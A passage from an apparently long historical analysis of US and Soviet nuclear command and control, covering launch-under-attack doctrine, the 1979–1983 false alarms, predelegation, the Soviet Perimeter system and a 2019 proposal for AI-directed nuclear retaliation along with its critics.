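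The argument has returned as China's arsenal has grown. The Alexander Hamilton Society article proposes, for example, that the United States could begin by striking an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait while leaving Chinese missile silos alone. It also acknowledges that reserving weapons for limited strikes is a bigger drawback now than in 1974, when the United States had 7,940 deployed nuclear weapons. The arsenal is now much smaller, so the reserved weapons take up a larger share of it.

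### What Carter found in 1977

Soon after taking office in 1977, Jimmy Carter asked how the United States would conduct a limited nuclear war. His secretary of defense, Harold Brown, reported in August that officials had never fully met several of NSDM-242's requirements. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, summed up the position for Carter in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine* as "a doctrine but with only part of the capability to implement it". He also told Carter that exercises required by the directive "never took place", so Nixon and his successor, Gerald Ford, had not gone through the rehearsals meant to make the options familiar.

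Commanders had prepared limited options, and Carter received a list of the approved ones. Most aimed at a military result, such as defending a particular area. Planners could calculate whether an attack would destroy a target, but they had no comparable way to judge whether it would persuade a government to negotiate. No one had devised an acceptable way for the president, diplomats and commanders to work together once a limited war had begun. The Pentagon had started a series of war simulations to teach senior officials about these problems.

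Brzezinski called the procedure for a limited nuclear war "not very realistic", because the Soviets preferred to attack command centres at the start of a conflict. Most fixed command centres could have been destroyed. Desmond Ball later argued against controlled nuclear war mainly on the grounds that command systems might not survive.

The new approach to general war had made even less difference. NSDM-242 directed planners to target the institutions and industries that the Soviet Union would need to recover, rather than its people. Analysts found that the first SIOP written on this basis reduced expected Soviet deaths by only about 2 per cent, because the institutions were in the cities, where the people lived.

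Brown nevertheless advised keeping NSDM-242 while he studied alternatives, because a new policy would take at least two years to become a war plan. Carter agreed to visit SAC and to hear a briefing on the limited options.

The studies that followed led to Presidential Directive 59, which Carter signed on 25 July 1980. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) describes it, and the directive that Ronald Reagan issued the following year, as extensions of the 1974 policy. Carter's directive gave more weight to Soviet military forces, leadership and command systems, and less to the industries needed for recovery. It also called for forces and communications that could last through a long nuclear conflict, and for staffs that could design new attacks during it. This "countervailing strategy", as Brown called it, was meant to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win a nuclear war of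 any size.

The directive addressed some of the gaps Brown had reported, but it made greater demands on the weakest part of the system. A president could order a single prepared strike with one message, but to fight for weeks he would need working sensors to see what had happened, surviving advisers and a way to reach the forces again. The directive's emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders also made it more important that he could hold back those strikes, since he would need someone in Moscow who could agree to stop fighting.

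### Why the guidance took so long to reach the plan

SIOP-5 came seven years after Nixon's first briefing. It took five years for the president to approve the new policy, and planners would not officially begin until he had. The technical work of writing the plan took only about two years, even though a major change in policy meant changing targets, command procedures, training and intelligence requirements, and the forces had to keep a usable plan throughout.

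Part of the delay arose because the Joint Chiefs wrote the targeting policy behind the SIOP until 1976, with the secretary of defense approving it. When Kissinger asked officers for alternatives, they were defending their own document. They also decided how much he could learn about it, as his visit to Omaha showed. Even after he had persuaded Laird and Schlesinger, civilians and officers each waited for the other to go first, because planners needed to know what message a strike should send and officials wanted to see the strike options before deciding.

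Only the president could have settled this quickly, and Nixon spent little time on it. He declined to press for a study in 1970, and by the time he signed NSDM-242 he was trying to stay in office during the Watergate scandal.

The SIOP's design made it hard to tell afterwards whether planners had followed the guidance. As in 1961, they still allocated whatever weapons they had, so a growing arsenal could mean more warheads for the same objectives. A president could change the written aims and still get much the same attack plan, as the 2 per cent fall in expected deaths showed.

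Civilians began to check the details closely only at the end of the Cold War. Between 1989 and 1991 Franklin Miller, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led a review of the target lists for Secretary Dick Cheney. Fred Kaplan describes the review in *The Bomb* (2020). Miller's staff found that the plan assigned nearly 700 weapons to Moscow and its surroundings. Planners had treated related targets as separate requirements. For example, they might aim weapons at an army's tanks, the factory that built them and the mill that supplied the factory's steel. They had also found targets for the weapons available without first asking how much destruction the president's guidance called for.

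The review led to deep cuts in the target list and in the number of weapons the plan required. General Lee Butler, who took command of SAC in January 1991, went through the targets himself and removed many more. Cheney's backing got Miller's staff access to the individual targets and the weapons aimed at them, access that Kissinger had lacked in 1970.

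## Warning time and the study of nuclear command, 1979–1993

On 1 October 1979 a new version of the American war plan, SIOP-5D, gave the president the option of launch under attack, which meant firing the Minuteman missiles after sensors reported a Soviet attack and before the first warheads landed. If he took too long to decide, the warheads could destroy the missiles before they were launched.

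By 1979 the war plan gave presidents options for limited strikes, but Pentagon officials had begun to admit that the command system might not survive long enough to use them. Over the next fourteen years a small group of scholars made this the central problem. While civilians since Kennedy's time had asked whether the plan contained alternatives, these scholars asked whether anyone would be able to choose one and get the order through.

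### Launch under attack enters the plan

SAC planners had considered the idea since at least 1968. They worried that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman silos to keep the missiles from launching. According to the National Security Archive (2019), they thought a "fire on warning" doctrine was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". In the early 1970s, new infrared satellites made the doctrine more practical by detecting launches almost 30 minutes before impact. Harold Brown, then a scientist advising on arms control, told Kissinger that a capability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Later, as Carter's secretary of defense, he supported the new option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence.

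In 1978 Brown's own analysts pointed out that the president and every possible successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide almost at once. They wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a ...".

William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wanted to cancel the option. He thought the sensors were not good enough to show that the silos were under attack. The missiles would also strike "empty Soviet silos", and their explosions could destroy the warheads of any larger attack the president ordered a few minutes later. His memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. SAC persuaded Brown that Minutemen alone could not meet the plan's objectives, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option.

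### The president's minutes

A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive. Radars in the far north gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), so they would have confirmed the satellite report about halfway through the flight. RAND analysts calculated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. The president therefore had to decide by about minute 23 for them to reach that altitude before the Soviet missiles arrived.

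The table adds the assumption that officers need five minutes after the radar report to compare the data, reach the president and explain the options. The submarine column uses the worst case that Pentagon analysts examined in 1981, with an assumed time for radar contact.

| Minutes after launch | Long-range missiles from the Soviet Union | Missiles from submarines close to shore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos | First missile breaks the surface |
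| 1 | Satellites detect the heat | Satellites detect the heat |
| 2 | Officers begin to confer | Coastal radar detects the missiles |
| 3.5 | | First attacks on command posts and communications |
| 7 | | The president's briefing would have ended |
| 15 | Northern radars confirm the attack | |
| 20 | The president's briefing ends | |
| 23 | Last moment to order a launch | |
| 30 | First warheads reach the silos | |
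| **Time left to decide** | **About 3 minutes** | **None** |

The 1981 analysts found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order in 3.5 minutes. Missiles from a submarine farther out would allow more time. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, puts their flight time at 15 minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. If radar detected those missiles at minute 5 and the briefing ended at minute 10, the president would have about five minutes to decide and get an order out of Washington.

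The Soviets could also have launched land-based and submarine missiles together, and the submarine missiles would then have shortened the time for responding to the land-based ones. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the false alarms of 1980, warned in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that submarine missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts early in an attack. After that, the country would depend mainly on the aircraft that had already taken off.

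Published estimates of the time a president would have to decide vary. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's national security staff, put it at three to seven minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, allows two or three at best, while NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, allows up to twelve. The differences probably depend on when each author starts counting and how much checking comes first. In the timeline above, a president who acted on the satellite report alone could hear the briefing by minute 6 and have 17 minutes to think, but would not have confirmation from the second kind of sensor.

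### Could anyone control a limited war?

Desmond Ball, the historian of American strategy, answered this question in a 1981 paper. LIN (1983) condensed it for an online discussion list in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?*. Ball began with how different strategies place different demands on a command system. Massive retaliation requires only one order, so any equipment beyond what is needed to send it is a backup, but in a long, controlled war that extra equipment becomes essential.

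Ball then described the weaknesses of the command equipment. Missiles could destroy the fixed command centres, which also contained the only terminals for the "Hot Line" to Moscow. An attack on Washington would therefore cut the link just when leaders needed it to stop the war. Command aircraft eventually had to land, and had too little room for much information processing. Burning natural gas had temporarily blinded two American satellites in 1975. Nuclear explosions could black out high-frequency radio and produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. He estimated that 2 per cent of Soviet warheads could leave the system unable to support a measured response.

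Political pressure would make restraint even harder. After heavy casualties, leaders would face public demands for revenge or surrender, and might want to use weapons before losing contact with them. Ball concluded that the real choice was between large-scale retaliation and no response.

He did not claim that a few explosions would bring down the whole system, or that American forces could not receive an order to retaliate. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a single small strike, which needs one message. It is much stronger against the long, controlled war that Carter's 1980 directive required the United States to prepare for. The argument also depends on the Soviets choosing to attack the command system, though he expected serious damage to the system even if they avoided attacking it.

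John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, drew a more alarming conclusion from the same weaknesses. A few command centres and communication links controlled thousands of weapons, so an attacker could paralyse a force it could not destroy. He called this "decapitation". Neither side would want to try it in an ordinary crisis, but if leaders became convinced that war was unavoidable, striking the other side's command first would offer their best chance of limiting the retaliation. Because both sides would know this, each would have more reason to strike early. Buying more missiles would not help, because the weak point was the command system.

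Decapitation would still be a desperate gamble. Surviving commanders might retaliate anyway, and the attacker would have killed the people who could order them to stop. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became secretary of defense, also noted that such fears had become so prominent because officials had begun to speak openly about them. The officials thought command systems would otherwise never get enough attention. Their warnings may have been correct, but they were also arguments for more funding.

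One protection against decapitation is to give commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in advance, as Eisenhower did. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Peter Feaver treated the always/never dilemma as a problem of civilian control over the military, and distinguished two ways of managing it. Under "assertive" control, civilians keep the codes or even the weapons, which guards against unauthorized use but may prevent retaliation if the civilians die. Under "delegative" control, officers can act without them, which makes retaliation more certain but restraint less certain. American practice combined the two, with coded locks on some weapons and advance authority for some commanders. Short warning times favour delegation. Arrangements for surviving an attack can therefore weaken a president's practical control over nuclear weapons even though he keeps full legal authority over them.

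### Alerts that feed on each other

Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) examined how alerts on two sides can reinforce each other before either fires. In peacetime many safeguards keep nuclear weapons from being used, and an alert removes some of them. Crews board aircraft, submarines leave port and commanders prepare to act alone. The other side's sensors detect these movements, and its officers take precautions of their own, which the first side may then see as confirmation of its original fear. Bracken argued that the two warning systems had become so closely coupled that in a crisis they would behave almost like one system, with no one in charge of it. He based his comparison with 1914 on this argument.

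A harmless fault could be dangerous in these conditions if it coincided with a real alert. After the false alarms of 1980, journalists asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet officers who saw the American precautions might set off a "chain reaction". He could not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had similar safeguards.

The known alarms did not set off such a reaction. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained five days after the November 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but he may have learned of it from American newspapers. But none of the alarms came during a direct military confrontation, so they did not test the situation that worried Bracken most. Bracken (2024) still considers communications the biggest military vulnerability, and one that most analysts overlook.

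### November 1979 and June 1980

NORAD, the North American air-defence command in Colorado, constantly dealt with doubtful signals. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four of those led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. Officers had never called a missile attack conference, the next step, which would have brought in the president.

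On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that no one could reproduce exactly how it happened. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how screens in Colorado, at SAC and in the Pentagon showed what looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and silos. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

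Brown explained in a report to Carter how officers had recognized the false alarm. Odom forwarded the report to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly, and their officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Brown wrote that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

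Other accounts are less reassuring than Brown's. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no one had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown was writing close to the event with access to the people involved, but he also had reason to defend the system.

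The June 1980 fault began in a safety feature, the test messages that NORAD continually sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At about 2.26 in the morning on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 long-range missiles, while the Pentagon's showed different numbers at different times. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at every post soon realised that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts' displays showed different attacks.

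Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, supposedly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and this caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers reappeared, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. They thought it prudent to move the crews, since bombers had only minutes to escape and could not attack without further orders. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Soviet nuclear forces, is more critical in a reconstruction for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023). He asks why officers with direct sensor data followed their checklists through so many steps. On 6 June SAC kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes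 after the conference ended. He suggests it might have helped if the checklist had let officers record that they did not trust the display.

The senators are right that every step taken was reversible. Podvig's criticism matters for irreversible steps, because officers who follow a checklist against their own judgment at the start may also do so later. After June, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's message with direct sensor data before alerting the crews. NORAD also installed a display that showed its staff what they were sending to everyone else.

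One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Gates recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. Gates mentions the exercise tapes blamed for the November alarm, but Kimball dates the episode to 3 June 1980. The hour and the number of missiles fit June better, and Odom wrote that he monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night.

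### What Stanislav Petrov prevented

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, which had formally entered service nine months earlier. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. It classified the launches as an attack and automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found nothing wrong, but could not see any missiles in the satellite image. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

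He had several reasons. He did not expect an attack without warning, thought the Americans would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and distrusted the new system. Investigators later found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the popular version, in which Petrov's restraint prevented a devastating counterattack. Podvig disputes this in an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), arguing that at least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm and that Soviet procedure called for waiting until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. In this account, leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but is not one. Chatham House takes a middle position and credits Petrov with calming a situation that could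 have led to that command.

The dispute depends on whether the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. Podvig replies that geography prevented it, because the Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough. His account seems more convincing for 1983, when the satellites were new and unreliable. But in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents on such incidents are available. He praises Petrov's decision and says no one knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

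### Sagan's test of two theories

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used the false alarms as part of its evidence in comparing two theories about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow had developed one of them, normal accident theory, in the 1980s. He argued that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that are both complex, so small faults can combine in ways no one foresees, and tightly coupled, so each step follows the last too quickly for people to interrupt. Adding backups can increase the danger because it makes the system more complex.

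Scholars of high reliability were more optimistic. They had studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and thought leaders could keep accidents extremely rare by putting safety first, providing backups, training staff to act on their own judgment and learning from mistakes.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the second theory. Sagan therefore searched the records for close calls and asked what had caused them and whether anyone had learned from them. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force was hurrying its first Minuteman missiles into service in Montana. The secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that safety precautions would delay any launch by hours, but crews could have launched the missiles immediately. Sagan found that the staff had improvised procedures that "seriously compromised" safety.

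The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 offer some support for both high reliability theory and Perrow's theory. Separate sensors exposed both errors, as high reliability theory would predict. But a test caused the first error and a message used to check the communication lines caused the second, and Perrow considered safety measures of this kind a source of accidents. The evidence on whether the commands learned from the alarms is also mixed. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, while SAC responded on 6 June as it had on 3 June.

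Sagan argued that the outcome had depended partly on luck, and that officials blamed a chip or a tape when the design was at fault. A false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have ended worse. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles had led to a threat assessment conference.

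His case shows clearly that the system could fail, but less clearly how likely it was to cause a war. Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, so decades without a catastrophe cannot refute it. According to Podvig, Soviet operators knew that their equipment was unreliable and readily doubted it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres, and only one obeyed. More reliable equipment would produce fewer false alarms, but operators might be slower to question those that remained.

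### An option or a requirement

Blair thought that the weakness of the command system had changed the nature of presidential decisions. *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) draws on his discussions with American and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers. He started from the problem that Ball and Steinbruner described. If the command system may not survive the first explosions, planners cannot count on retaliating afterwards, so they prepare to launch before impact. They must then fit the warning assessment, the president's briefing and the launch drill into the flight time of a missile. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and said that the whole command system was "geared to this timing".

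The evidence required before a launch also became weaker. By Blair's account, SAC had used "launch under attack" to mean a response that waited until the attack was confirmed. The Joint Chiefs' definition required only a warning from sensors. A president would join this process near its end, with minutes left and officers waiting for him to give the number of an option. He could refuse, but everyone else would be following a procedure in which launching was the next step. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) still wanted changes to keep presidents from being pushed into hasty retaliation.

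Defenders reply that launch under attack is an option, not a requirement. Reagan's 1981 directive said that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about its response. Carter's earlier directive had also called for prepared options while denying that launch on warning was American policy. Defenders argue that having the option deters an attack on the silos, and that the president can still wait because the submarines will survive.

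This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a president must launch, but Blair's claim was about what a president would probably do with three minutes and a room full of people trained to launch. His argument is weakest on submarines, since a president who trusts them has little reason to hurry. But submarines still need an order from someone who is alive to send it, so whether a president can really wait depends as much on the command system as on the weapons. Launching quickly was not dependable either. In 1981, Pentagon analysts found that the chance of the command system reliably carrying out a launch under attack was "extremely low".

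### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent public argument concerns the journalist Annie Jacobsen's claim that a president would have six minutes to choose a response, and the 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*, about a single missile heading for the United States. New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch* discusses both, and repeats Jacobsen's statement that American policy is "launch on warning", which leaves out the president's freedom to wait. A more troubling possibility is that the president, who has the most authority, may have had the least practice. Dan Karbler, a retired general who advised the film-makers, believes that Reagan was the last president to take part in one of the nuclear exercises.

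Warrior Maven cites Senators Hart and Goldwater to argue that claims of a near miss in 1980 are greatly exaggerated. The senators did reach that conclusion, but they also expected more false alerts and relied on the staff to recognise them.

Russia has meanwhile moved closer to the American position, at least in public. Its 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use if Russia had "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to it or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads both as allowing launch on warning, but he thinks they may be meant mainly to keep an attacker guessing, and that Russia probably still follows its old practice of waiting for explosions. Reagan's directive also aimed to keep an attacker guessing. If Bracken was right, officers have more reason to fear the other side's alerts when they do not know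 whether it would launch on warning.

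## Systems built to launch if leaders are dead or silent

A first strike could kill a country's leaders or cut them off, a danger John Steinbruner called decapitation. Someone else must then be able to order retaliation. The United States gave certain commanders permission in advance to order it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker and carry their order to the missiles by rocket. Both arrangements made retaliation more certain by weakening the leaders' control. Under both, silence from the capital was a possible sign of attack.

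### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s Eisenhower let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. He signed a broader authorization on 22 May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) names the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among the commanders who received this power. They could use it only if they had no time or no means to reach higher authority, and only until they could speak to the president or a successor.

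The instructions listed which attacks would justify a nuclear response, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. Commanders could not use nuclear weapons over a border skirmish. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a February 1957 draft from The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to military targets and to no more weapons than necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. The Atlantic commander also had to tell his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. A president who regained contact might still have been able to stop part of the attack.

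Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority would spread. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, he said at a meeting in June 1958 that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He did not want the commander of an army in Europe, for example, to receive it without his specific approval. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

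The instructions still did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led troops had overrun those forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. A broken communications link could also have given him this authority while the president was alive and well.

Commanders still held instructions giving them advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Bundy warned Kennedy about the instructions in January 1961, but Kennedy left them in force. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that the instructions called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead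 or missing, even after a conventional or accidental attack. Johnson approved a change that allowed a more limited response.

Blair (2014) writes that presidents also extended the authority to some mid-ranking generals and admirals, which Eisenhower had tried to prevent. Blair believed that such arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s and probably longer. When officials released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, the Pentagon apparently kept some passages secret because they related to current war plans. This is weak evidence that predelegation continues, since those passages may concern something else.

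### How Perimeter would have worked

Soviet leaders disliked giving officers so much independence. Engineers began work on Perimeter in the 1970s. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the first missile relayed a launch order by radio to the second, which then flew from a silo in Kazakhstan to a test area in Kamchatka. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

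Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, later discussed it with Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. The table combines that account with the one by Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation | Leaders send the preliminary command that enables a launch order | Humans |
| 2. Detection | Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by their shock waves, light and radiation | Machines |
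| 3. Contact check | Equipment tests whether links to the General Staff still work | Machines |
| 4. Decision | Duty officers in a protected bunker decide whether to launch | Humans |
| 5. Transmission | Command rockets fly over the country and broadcast the order | Machines |
| 6. Launch | Surviving silo missiles fire without their crews | Machines |

Perimeter could also shut down at the third step, if the links still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, because someone was presumably alive to order retaliation. If the links had failed, Thompson writes, launch authority would pass immediately to whoever was on duty in the bunker. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that there were three duty officers.

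These accounts differ on when Perimeter would be switched on. In Thompson's account, a high official would do so during a crisis. Podvig believes that leaders would normally have sent the preliminary command only after the early-warning system had detected missiles. In that case, satellites or radars would have reported an attack before the ground sensors reported explosions. If leaders activated Perimeter early in a crisis, it could stay active for days, and the officers might have to decide whether to launch without earlier warning of missiles.

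### How much of it was automatic

In 1993 Blair wrote that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" once the top commanders were dead. He mentioned a small team at the radio station, but only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and he described equipment that would compose the launch order by itself. Yarynich had been his source and later corrected him. The last steps did work without people, but the decision to begin them belonged to the officers in the bunker, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*

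The journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) also describes duty officers who make the final decision, though some of his wording can suggest otherwise. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes him as saying that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order. A 2012 West Hawaii Today essay on Yarynich's life calls the system "partially automatic", which fits the evidence better.

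Yarynich's account deserves the most weight because he had inside knowledge of the system. But he was also proud of it, telling Thompson that it was "very, very nice", so he had some reason to stress its safeguards.

Soviet officials considered taking the launch decision away from the duty officers. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed close and told the enemy that they had done so. From then on, explosions and lost contact would have been enough to start a launch. The memorandum shows that the Soviet Union had not adopted the idea, and Podvig knows of no document showing that Perimeter ever ran this way in Soviet times.

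### Could it make leaders more patient?

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait instead of launching at once, because if the warning was real, someone would retaliate even if the attack killed the leader. If the warning was false, no missiles would be launched.

Invented figures show why this might work. Suppose a leader thinks a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being real. If he launches at once, there is a 90 per cent chance that he is starting a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose also that, if he waits and the attack is real, retaliation has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding without Perimeter and a 90 per cent chance with it. The risk that waiting leaves a real attack unanswered is then 8 per cent without Perimeter (0.1 × 0.8) and 1 per cent with it (0.1 × 0.1).

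The argument is sound, but the history supports it only modestly. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders already planned to wait for nuclear explosions, Perimeter probably supported an existing policy. If Blair is right that they adopted launch on warning, Perimeter did not reassure them enough to do without that option.

Secrecy also limited Perimeter's ability to deter an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union has built an automatic retaliation device and told nobody. Soviet leaders could feel safer waiting whether or not Washington knew about Perimeter. But American planners who did not know about it might still have thought that killing those leaders would prevent retaliation. Belyakov's proposal, despite its dangers, would have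 included a warning to American planners.

False signals are a more serious problem. An earthquake might disturb seismic sensors, but it would not produce the light and radiation of a nuclear explosion, so comparing several kinds of sensor helps rule out such false alarms. The check on communications adds less protection than it seems to, because a single nuclear weapon that exploded in Moscow by accident could both set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff. If leaders had already activated Perimeter because of a crisis, the duty officers would have to decide whether one explosion justified retaliation.

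Perimeter's crew could refuse to launch, but they probably could not choose a smaller response. Blair described the result of a launch as a massive salvo. Perimeter resembled SIOP-62 in this respect, except that its crew would have known far less than a president about what was happening.

### A proposal for an American version

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They worried that "attack-time compression" might leave a president without enough time to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

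Lowther and McGiffin considered three solutions. The United States could build forces and command systems better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that the rivals had equally short warning and a reason to negotiate. All three had drawbacks, so they suggested a fourth. The president would decide in advance how to answer various kinds of attack, and AI would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

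The proposal was more hesitant than *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) suggested in summing it up as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI was "no panacea", that it might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree", and that they cared less about which solution the country chose than about getting it to face the problem. They also saw that a system that learns from experience would be hard to build, because no one can practise nuclear war repeatedly as a computer practises the board game Go.

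In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst O'Brien (2019) replied that they had exaggerated the threat. Russia's new hypersonic glider, the Avangard, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach the command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do threaten Washington, but they already did during the Cold War.

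O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the information available in a nuclear crisis. A Go program has the position of every piece on the board, but a launch system would depend on sensors that an enemy may feed false data before a war and destroy once it begins. AI has become far more capable since 2019, which weakens his doubts about how well a machine could interpret ambiguous evidence. But even a better program cannot get data from a destroyed sensor, and it may have no way to detect that all its sources are wrong.

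He did want AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected them sooner would have given Kennedy better information while leaving the decisions to him.

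To deal with the shortage of time, O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. He also suggested that American submarines could carry "letters of last resort", as British ones do. In Britain's sealed letters, the prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A letter is a form of predelegation, but it can instruct the commander not to retaliate.

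Lowther and McGiffin presented their system as more advanced than Perimeter because it would assess the incoming threat and choose the response itself. This also makes it harder to justify. Perimeter could encourage leaders to wait because it did nothing until nuclear weapons had exploded and the General Staff had fallen silent. A system designed to respond before a missile arrived in six minutes would presumably have to act on warning alone, so a false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to notice the mistake. The president would have had plenty of time to choose the responses in advance, but without knowing the circumstances in which they would be used. Later American pledges of human control over nuclear launches rule out such a system.

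### What Russians said in 2025 and 2026

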